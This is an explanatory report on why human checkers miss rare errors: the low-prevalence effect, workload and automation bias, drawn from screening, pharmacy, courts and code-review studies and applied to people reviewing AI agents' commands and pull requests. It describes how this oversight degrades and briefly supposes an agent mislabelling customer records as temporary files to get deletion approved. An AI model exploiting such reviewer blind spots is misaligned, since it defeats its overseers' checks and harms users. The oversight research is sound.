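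The searcher also has to decide when to give up. Stopping early and answering "absent" is often wrong when half the displays contain a T, but nearly always right when only one in fifty does, so people learn to stop early when targets are rare. Donnelly and colleagues report that people look at fewer objects per picture as targets become rarer. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students the letter task with a T in either 50% or 10% of displays. At 10%, students who took longer before answering "absent" were much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79 between time and accuracy. Stopping early is more likely to cause a miss when guidance is weaker, because the searcher may quit before their eyes reach the target.

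Finally, the searcher may look straight at the T and not report it. People who rarely see a target have a higher response threshold, meaning they need more evidence before they report one. In the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, people were slower to recognise rare targets they had already looked at, and more often failed to report them.

Weaker guidance and early stopping reduce the share of errors the checker looks at, while a higher threshold reduces the share they recognise. Both losses can be substantial. In an eye-tracking experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for two rare letters among 24 and missed 32% of them. They never looked at about 18% of the targets and looked at another 14% without reporting them, so they recognised about 83% of the targets they looked at.

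Researchers still disagree about how much each change contributes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early stopping as the explanation for the extra misses when the display keeps changing. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, people took just as long to answer "absent" when targets were rare as when they were common.

A simpler explanation is habit. Someone who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker note that other researchers failed to replicate this, and that Mitroff later reported a low-prevalence effect. According to Chen and Howe, habit explains some misses in simple displays but not in difficult ones. Haste doesn't seem to fully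 explain the effect either. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes an abstract describing a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as expected with a lower threshold, but people didn't give the very frequent "present" answers any faster.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's thresholds for reporting a target were 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from everything else differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ in either respect.

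The 1.8 estimate is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that studies with weak results go unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, which few real checkers find out. Caruso and colleagues cite a road-hazard experiment in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with such feedback. When people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect, leading them to count borderline cases as members of the rare category.

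### Cancers slipped into routine screening

The most realistic test took place in the breast-screening service of a Boston hospital. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) took mammograms from 50 women with confirmed cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and added them to the normal workload over nine months. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case while reading it. Each case was read by only one radiologist. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little to change what the radiologists expected.

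Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half the cases now showed cancer. The miss rate was 12%, compared with 30% in the clinic. The false rejection rate, here the share of normal mammograms called abnormal, was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, but this difference was not statistically significant.

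The radiologists could see the cancers they had missed. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The formula for d′ turns these rates into a measure of ability:

clinic: d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37

laboratory: d′ = z(0.88) − z(0.27) = 1.175 + 0.613 = 1.79

The response threshold has a similar formula, −½[z(c) + z(f)]. It is zero when a checker sets the cutoff midway between the average faulty item and the average sound one, and positive when the checker needs more evidence than that to call an item faulty.

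| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 88% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 27% |
| Ability (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Response threshold | 0.16 | −0.28 |

On these figures, the radiologists in the clinic demanded more proof before flagging a case and were also less able to tell cancers from normal cases. If only their threshold had changed, a fall in the catch rate to 70% would have come with a false rejection rate of about 10%, half of what Evans and colleagues observed. But the clinic figures come from just 50 cancers and 50 normal cases. If every reading is treated as independent, the difference in ability is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance, while the difference in threshold is about three. The study is therefore good evidence that the radiologists' threshold was higher in the clinic, but weak evidence that their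 ability was lower.

Even so, the clinic threshold was low for work in which only 1% of cases are cancers. If missing a cancer were as bad as recalling a healthy woman, the best threshold would be the likelihood ratio of 99 worked out earlier. The clinic threshold was about 1.2, so the radiologists were acting as if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad. That doesn't look careless, yet they still missed cancers that they would have reported in the laboratory.

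The study's weakness is that the settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and recalling an imaginary patient had no consequences, so they had less reason to hold back. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that the pattern of errors resembles the one in controlled experiments. Their reply is reasonable on motivation, but it doesn't address the radiologists' stronger reason to avoid false alarms in the clinic, which would produce the same pattern.

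A cleaner experiment would be very difficult to run. If even 10% of the mammograms in a clinic showed cancer, the radiologists would notice at once, and a laboratory study at 1% would require each of them to read thousands of normal cases. Wolfe suggests that rarity causes perhaps half of the errors in cancer screening. This is an upper estimate because it attributes nearly all of the difference between the clinic and the laboratory to rarity.

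### Studies that found no effect

Two studies of radiologists are often cited against these results. In a laboratory study by David Gur and his colleagues, changing the share of abnormal images made no difference to overall accuracy. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which plots the catch rate against the false rejection rate at every possible threshold. A checker who starts to need more evidence before flagging an error moves along the curve without changing the area under it, so the radiologists could still have missed more abnormalities. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with the share of abnormal images, as they would if the threshold had changed.

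*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) is harder to reconcile with the rest, because radiologists missed a smaller share of the rarer, more serious lesions. Ten radiologists and ten novices saw lung scans for at most a second each. Harmless air pockets appeared in 40% of the scans, a suspicious type of nodule in 8% and cancer in 2%. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the air pockets, 1.7% of the nodules and 1.5% of the cancers. Novices missed 6.7%, 8.7% and 11.5%, but these differences were not statistically significant.

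The task was easy because the lesions were black, grey or white circles larger than the surrounding blood vessels. Nakashima and colleagues gave more weight to how participants answered. Participants had to press a key to identify the lesion, and half the scans contained one, so they never got into the habit of answering "absent". The radiologists also knew which lesions could be fatal.

Knowing the stakes may help, but it's unlikely to be enough, since every radiologist in the Boston clinic knew that cancer is serious. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people detected rare targets better when different targets earned different rewards, though prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. The Japanese result depends on few cancers. Each participant saw 40, so the radiologists' 1.5% miss rate is about six misses among all ten of them.

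### Putting known targets into the work

If people miss rare targets because they don't expect them, one remedy is to give them more targets to find. Researchers came to this after many other ideas had failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before answering, showing half the display at a time, and using an eye tracker to tell people which areas they hadn't looked at. The tendency to miss rare targets did disappear when people had to pick out the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. But this flags something in every picture, and the tendency came back when researchers then asked whether the chosen item was really a target.

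Wolfe and his colleagues had more success with bursts of common targets. People searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, interspersed with ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained one and people got feedback after each answer. They no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. But false alarms increased, so people had become more willing to report a target without getting better at telling bags with targets from bags without them. Chen and Howe say the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen pictures.

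Becker and colleagues instead spread the known targets out. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a T that appeared in 10% of them. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 probe trials, which were extra displays that always contained a T, and showed students where it was after they answered. Students found more of the ordinary Ts with the probes than without, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. The probes had also raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%.

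The benefit depended on what the probes contained. In another experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every probe showed the same letter, people got better at finding only that letter. When 80% of the probes showed one letter and 20% the other, and only some people received feedback, the catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequent letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the infrequent one, though the smaller increase could be chance. Probes without feedback still helped people find the frequent letter, so the gain seems to come mainly from expecting that letter more.

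Eye tracking helps explain why the gain didn't extend to other targets. With probes, people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, but they didn't examine more shapes before giving up. Probes mostly improved where people looked first, and looking first at T-like shapes doesn't help them find an O. Becker and colleagues point out that real threats may vary too much for probes to cover them all. Probes from one broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other threats in that category, but the team hasn't tested this.

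Chen and Howe compared inserted targets with a practice used in Australian breast screening, where two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. Having only one person read each image frees time for extra images with known targets, which Chen and Howe called catch trials. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe told the participants, who were mostly students, about the extra images because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

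In the more realistic of two experiments, the targets were blurry discs that looked like tumours. Catch trials raised the hit rate compared with double screening, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and people's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not improve. The other experiment, which used letters, found only weak evidence that this ability improved. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. People could become more willing to report Becker's letters without many more false alarms, because the letters were hard to confuse with anything else. The same willingness produced many more false alarms with the discs, which were easily confused with the background.

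Airports already insert known targets through threat image projection. Software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns at once that it was a test. GAO, the US government's audit office, lists this as one of the ways the country's airport security agency assesses its X-ray operators. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of working screeners in which projected threats appeared at a rate of 4%, far below the rates in the probe and catch-trial experiments but above the rate of real threats.

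According to Becker and colleagues, airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But those airports may differ from others in many ways, and outsiders can't check much because performance data are classified. The system's main proven use is to find out which operators need more training. It is less certain whether it also helps them catch real threats.

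### From pictures to commands and code

Caruso and colleagues combined experiments that used letters, shapes, objects, luggage and medical images. Participants in these experiments never had to read a command and work out what it would do. Some parts of the low-prevalence effect therefore apply to agent review more than others.

The change in threshold seems the most likely to carry over to reviewing AI agent work. Anyone who makes yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence has reason to require more evidence when what they are looking for is rare, whether they are judging a shadow on a mammogram or an odd file path. The effect also appears in tasks that involve little searching, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person, though in that case only when people received feedback.

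Early stopping should apply to long pieces of code, where the reviewer decides how many files to open and how carefully to read them. A reviewer who has found nothing serious in the last forty pull requests has learned that reading less is usually safe. A one-line command has little to scan, but the user can still stop early by not opening the folder it would delete.

Visual guidance applies to code review mostly by analogy, because colour and shape guide the eyes before a person has identified an object, and a bug seldom has a distinctive shape. The closest parallel is that developers find many more security flaws when someone tells them to look for security problems. This shows that expecting a flaw helps people find it, but being told to look is different from learning through long experience how often flaws occur.

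Habit may carry over directly to permission prompts, because users press the same key again and again, as people do in laboratory experiments. But habit is the explanation with the most disputed evidence. If it does cause missed errors, letting users undo their last approval would help only if the command had not yet run or its effects could be reversed.

A participant in an experiment who misses a target may learn about it a second later, but a user who approves a harmful command often sees the agent carry on as usual, so the approval seems right. If 1% of commands are dangerous and the user notices 13.6% of those, the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, the user sees a danger about once in 735 prompts. The user would reasonably conclude that dangers are much rarer than they are. Missing errors could therefore make a person more likely to miss the next one, although a single visible disaster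 would quickly correct the impression.

Making agents more reliable would still reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss. Going by the Boston figures, a fall in the base rate from 50% to 1% cuts missed errors from 6 per 100 items to 0.3. That is a twentyfold improvement, but it would have been fiftyfold if the miss rate had stayed at 12%. Reviewers are probably most likely to miss the kinds of error they have hardly ever seen. A user who often refuses commands that touch the wrong file gets regular practice at noticing wrong files, but perhaps none at noticing a command that sends a password to a stranger.

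## What volume and time pressure do to review

Volume can weaken review in three ways. Reviewers who get more items in the same hours have less time for each one. Long sessions tire them, so they may check later items less carefully even at the same pace. If work arrives faster than they can review it, a queue builds up until someone skips items or approves them with little scrutiny.

### Hours, items and minutes

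The time available for each item follows from three quantities. H is the number of hours all the checkers together can spend on review in a day, N is the number of items that arrive that day, and k is the share of those items that a person reviews at all. Then:

minutes per item = 60H / kN

Suppose four programmers each set aside an hour a day for review, and 24 pull requests arrive each day. They can spend ten minutes on each. If coding agents raise the number to 72, they can spend three minutes and twenty seconds on each, or spend ten minutes on a third of them and merge the rest unreviewed. If they keep to ten minutes and merge nothing unreviewed, the queue grows by 48 pull requests a day. After a five-day week it contains 240, which would take ten working days to review.

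How much a shorter check lowers the catch rate depends on the work. If a programmer reads a change at a steady pace but has to stop after a third of the time needed, they see only a third of the errors, and a catch rate of 60% would fall to 20%. A good reviewer can do better by going straight to the riskiest lines. But some errors take several minutes of thought to recognise, and a hurried reviewer might catch none of those.

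The formula leaves out tiredness, which depends on how long someone has been checking. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour, although the pointer moved no faster. People answering permission prompts also catch fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on.

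The right remedy depends on whether a checker is tired or rushed. A break helps a tired checker, but it makes a time shortage worse unless someone else takes over the work. Most workplace studies count items per shift or per day, which makes haste and tiredness hard to separate because a busy day can bring both.

### Medication orders in Houston

The best-known workload figures for pharmacists come from a large hospital in Houston, where pharmacists check doctors' medication orders before patients receive the drugs. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (Gorbach, 2013) covers this work from July 2011 to June 2012. Fifty pharmacists checked 1,887,751 orders, and the hospital's voluntary reporting system recorded 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders.

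Pharmacy Times reports 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when a pharmacist verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400. The error rate rose about fourfold from the lowest workload to the highest.

A pharmacist who verifies three times as many orders has three times as many chances to make a mistake, so volume makes checking worse only if errors rise faster than orders.

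The published rates are hard to convert to errors per order because it is unclear what a "shift" means. If it meant one pharmacist's shift, the lowest rate would be at least 12.9 errors per 100,000 orders (2.58 errors in 100 shifts of 200 orders), and the middle rate would be at least 21. Those rates can't easily average out to 4.87. The figures are consistent if a shift means the whole pharmacy's shift, with several pharmacists on duty. Three shifts a day for that year makes 1,098 shifts, and 92 errors in 1,098 shifts is 8.4 per 100, which is within the published range.

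On that reading, the number of orders in a shift is the workload per pharmacist times the number of pharmacists. The published summaries don't give staffing for each band. If it was the same in all three, dividing by the workload alone is enough to compare them:

| Orders per pharmacist per shift | Errors per 100 shifts | Assumed average workload | Errors per 100 shifts, for each 100 orders of workload |
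|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 2.58 | 150 | 1.7 |
| 201 to 400 | 8.44 | 300 | 2.8 |
| Over 400 | 11.11 | 450 | 2.5 |

Most of the fourfold rise is gone, leaving an increase of about 60% from the lowest band to the middle one, then a slight fall. Different assumptions about the average workload within each band can make the increase steeper or remove it.

The remaining increase also rests on very few errors. All three published rates and both totals fit counts of 4 errors in 155 shifts, 53 in 628 and 35 in 315. Other sets of counts fit too, but they also put only a handful of errors in the lowest band. If every order had carried the same risk, we would expect about 6, 49 and 37 errors. Chance could easily produce differences that small.

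The Houston figures show that busy shifts produce more errors, but they are not good evidence that a pharmacist is more likely to miss any particular error on a busy shift. Unequal staffing could change this conclusion in either direction. Gorbach found that error rates differed with the number of pharmacists on duty, so it is doubtful that staffing was equal across shifts.

Voluntary reporting adds a larger uncertainty. People on the busiest shifts presumably had the least time to file reports, in which case the reports would understate the effect of workload. The study's senior researcher, Kevin Garey, told Pharmacy Times that the process was "remarkably safe", but the low number of reports can't establish this. When observers re-examined doses that other hospital pharmacists had approved, 0.75% contained an error, about 150 times the rate of reported errors in Houston. The two tasks differ,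 but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

The study provides little evidence about tiredness. Error rates were highest on evening shifts, lower on day shifts and lowest on night shifts. The low rate at night could suggest that tiredness wasn't the main cause, but nights may also have been quieter.

In a survey of Nebraska pharmacists reported in *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a third had been involved in an error in the previous six months. They attributed most of the problems to workload that made them rush and check badly. One wrote that most of the errors they remembered had happened "under horrendous workloads". These accounts make it plausible that heavy workload weakens checking, although people may also find it easier to blame workload than inattention.

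### A legal limit on slides

Cervical screening is unusual in that the law limits how much one person may check. Screeners examine cells from smear tests under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. US federal rules allow each screener to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. People who screen for only part of the day have a proportionally lower limit. A screener who examines 100 slides in eight hours has an average of 4.8 minutes per slide, including any paperwork. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it every six months.

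Congress passed the underlying law in 1988, after The Wall Street Journal reported that overworked laboratory screeners, some of them paid by the slide, had missed cancers. The figure of 100 seems to be based more on professional judgement than on measurements of how accuracy changes with workload.

Better evidence came later, when laboratories adopted microscopes that use a computer to pick out the parts of a slide most worth examining. Screeners with this equipment could legally handle up to 200 slides a day. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) had screeners use one such system at increasing speeds and found that accuracy fell significantly above 100 slides a day. The study was small and can't fully separate the effects of haste from those of tiredness, but it measured accuracy directly, which the Houston study couldn't do. It suggests that a tool meant to save time can lead managers to set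 a pace that people can't sustain.

### Approval at speed in courts and insurance

Police in the United States generally need a judge's approval to search a home. An officer submits a sworn statement of the evidence, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it gives probable cause for the search. Utah uses an electronic system that records when a judge opens each application and when the judge decides on it.

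de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used those timestamps to measure how long judges spent on each application. According to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), they covered 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, and judges approved more than 3,000 of them in under a minute. The median review took three minutes. de Figueiredo and his co-authors report that judges approved over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. After taking length and complexity into account, they conclude that judges probably didn't read many of the approved warrants carefully, or didn't read them in full.

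Some of the quick approvals have innocent explanations. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) described a judge who spent 34 seconds on a five-page affidavit before allowing police to put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car. Court officials told the newspaper that a judge might have read and refused an earlier version, and then only needed to look at the changes. An officer might also submit several applications that repeat the same facts.

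The later study's figures can be used to roughly test the claim about resubmissions. If judges approved 93% of applications the first time and 98% in the end, only about 5% got through on a later attempt. Judges approved about one in ten applications within a minute, so resubmissions would explain only about half of these fast approvals, even if every one took less than a minute. Facts repeated across applications could explain more, but the published totals don't show how many applications shared them. Members of the Utah judiciary dispute the study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026).

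These figures don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many applications lacked probable cause. If only 1% did, judges could have caught all of them and still approved 98%. If 10% did, judges who refused 7% at first could have caught at most 70% of them. The final approval rate is even harder to interpret, because an officer may have added the missing evidence before trying again.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna used software to flag claims where the treatment didn't match its list of accepted diagnoses. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the report. Cigna disputed the account and said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures.

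The software produced the work under review, and an error would be denying a claim that Cigna should have paid. ProPublica's figures don't show how many such errors the software made or how many the doctors caught, so the software might have been right nearly every time.

Review time limits what a checker can have looked at. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so doctors working at that pace could hardly have caught an error that was visible only in the file. Three minutes may be enough for a short affidavit, but it is clearly too little for a long one that the judge hasn't seen before. Even when a checker takes plenty of time, the timestamp doesn't show whether they spent it reading.

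### Code review when AI multiplies the code

AI coding tools let programmers produce more code without giving reviewers more hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into the codebase. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

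Output per active developer doubled, from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. The median pull request also got longer, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company responded partly by lowering k, the share of items that a person reviews:

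| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Silent approvals (third row) stayed at about half of all pull requests, but there were many more pull requests, so the median reviewer gave roughly twice as many silent approvals each month as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

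That last figure suggests that each person could review only a fairly fixed number of pull requests in detail. Based on the shares in the table, the total number of commented reviews rose by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The rest of the growth was in silent approvals and pull requests that no person reviewed. The number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold.

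Approving code without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to read it, since good code may need no comment. But to keep reading everything as closely as before, the reviewers would have needed to spend much more time or read much faster.

He and colleagues measured the time from starting a change at the company to merging or closing it. The 90th percentile rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received a commented human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because more changes skipped detailed review.

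However, when the researchers compared the company's pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. So reviewers weren't singling out AI-written code for quick approval. The drop in detailed review seems to come from the total volume of work, as you would expect if reviewers were short of time.

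### Reviewers in open-source projects

Open-source projects show a similar shortage of comments. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects and counted the comments people left per thousand changed lines of code that a person had reviewed. By the second quarter of 2026, this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

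The share of ordinary pull requests that got a human review stayed at about 80%, but the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, or 2.8 times as much. If people had written the same number of comments as before, the number of comments per line of code would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level. The actual declines are close enough to that to suggest that human commenting didn't grow with the code, as at the company that He and colleagues studied.

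Comments per line is a crude measure of attention, though. AI systems often write more lines than a person would for the same task, and a longer function doesn't necessarily need more comments. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention, which seems about right. Their clearest sign of missing review comes from accounts that use automation to get at least 300 pull requests merged in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and under 30% by the end, although the fall was smaller among projects that stayed active throughout.

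*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over time as they reviewed pull requests from coding agents. Each reviewed at least ten, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

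A growing backlog would explain the longer wait and perhaps the shorter reviews, but it doesn't explain the rise in approvals for agent code well. Overload should make reviewers more lenient with everybody's code, but in the same projects, approval rates for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while those for agents rose. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had got used to approving agent code by reflex. They didn't measure the code's quality, so they can't rule out that agents got better and deserved more approvals.

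A follow-up on the same data weakens the case that reviewers became careless. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) checked whether comments became less varied in vocabulary, less informative, less technical or less likely to ask for a specific change. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but none of the four measures showed a steady decline, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Reviewers may have stopped to comment less often but still reviewed properly when they did, or they may have found less to complain about.

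### How much human review is there?

Even the amount of human review is hard to measure from public records. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

In projects where the researchers could compare the two, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. The low overall figure therefore seems to have more to do with which projects use agents than with reviewers neglecting agents' work in particular. Duma and colleagues also counted silent approvals as no review, so the true rate of human review must be higher.

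People who take part in a review aren't always checking the work, either. In the same projects, 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Some of these instructions probably follow from a careful reading of the code, but others may just pass on an error message.

Review may even be increasing. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, which stayed at about 14%. But for 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agent-written pull requests get more independent review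 than human-written ones if that developer's check counts as independent, and less if it doesn't.

These results don't all contradict the company's. Open-source maintainers can leave a pull request they have no time to read unmerged for months, while a company with a target to double its merged pull requests has a strong reason to find a quicker way to merge them. More code leads to less review only if people insist on merging it at the same rate.

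### Two readings of flat reverts

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests after human review decreased. One would expect that share to grow if less review let more bad code through. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

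One explanation is that the lost reviews weren't catching much. The AI-written code may have been sound, or automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for. Studies that trace bugs to the changes that introduced them support this explanation. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests written by agents with 2,275 written by people. The agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to contain a change that later needed a bug fix, though most of the differences could be due to chance. The agents may also have had easier tasks, and the method finds only bugs that somebody has noticed and fixed.

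The other explanation is that the errors exist but nobody has found them yet. A team with too little time to review code may also have too little time to investigate strange behaviour in the finished product. Programmers often fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it, and some faults take months to cause trouble. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

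The researchers estimate that AI use multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests of all kinds. The extra fixes might be repairs to newly written AI code, or they might be for old bugs that developers finally had time to fix. The researchers couldn't tell which without the company's records of reported problems.

Even a real loss of catches would barely show up in the revert rate. Suppose a human review with comments catches 20% to 65% of flaws, the range found for code reviewers working alone, and that silent approvals and automated reviews catch nothing. When commented reviews fall from 39% to 21% of pull requests, the share of all flaws that human reviewers catch falls by nearly half, from 8–25% to 4–14%. Because most flaws were already escaping, the share that escapes rises by only about 4% to 16% in relative terms.

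A change of that size would be easy to miss in monthly revert counts, especially if people notice only some of the flaws. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and their data support that. But the data can't show that silent approvals are harmless, or even that human review at the company still catches half of what it used to. To find out, the company could plant known errors in some pull requests or have someone re-examine a random sample of the silently approved ones.

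If the error rate in new code stayed the same, the company would also be merging over three times as many flaws as before, because the number of changes had grown by that much. The revert rate can stay flat despite this increase because it is measured per pull request, but users are exposed to the total number of flaws.

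## How trust in the producer changes what a checker sees

A checker with plenty of time may still miss errors because they trust whoever did the work. When the producer is a machine, psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. This bias comes from the checker's expectations of the producer, while the low-prevalence effect comes from the rarity of errors. The two often occur together, since a reliable producer earns trust and makes few errors.

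Trust can lower the catch rate in three ways. Suppose an agent asks a programmer to let it delete a folder that it describes as temporary files. The programmer may check less, by not opening the folder. They may open it but anchor on the agent's description, and see temporary files where someone else would have seen customer records. Or they may explain away the evidence, by noticing a customer's name on a file and deciding that the agent must have made a spare copy. Checking less reduces the share of errors the programmer looks at, while anchoring and explaining away reduce the share they recognise. A button that opens the folder would therefore help only a programmer who wasn't going to look.

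### Failing to look and discounting what one sees

Skitka's *Automation* describes the best-known early experiments, which were done for NASA in the 1990s. Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever an event occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at 6 others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

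When the aid gave no prompt, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. The two groups therefore caught 59% and 97% of the events. (The NASA report prints 65% for the first percentage, which doesn't match its own average.) When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed on average that 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were, so doubting a machine in general evidently isn't enough to make people check it.

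To test whether the students had skipped the gauges or had read them and believed the computer anyway, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which an airliner's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students were told how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They did this 18 times with different reliabilities. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. A similar scenario about a car gave −0.01. Skitka concluded that people follow bad instructions mainly because they don't look at anything else.

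That conclusion is reasonable for students in a button-pressing task, but the scenarios showed both readings and their reliability side by side, which few workplaces do. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots in a flight simulator not only failed to look but also, when explaining their decisions, tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had never appeared.

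Eye tracking provides the most direct evidence that people check less when an AI assists them. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that for cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time with the AI. The study is small and its cases included far more AI errors than usual, but it shows that a missing warning can mislead a checker, just as a wrong warning can.

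### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In the most cited recent experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system so that they could decide when it would be wrong. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

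| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Correct ratings over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

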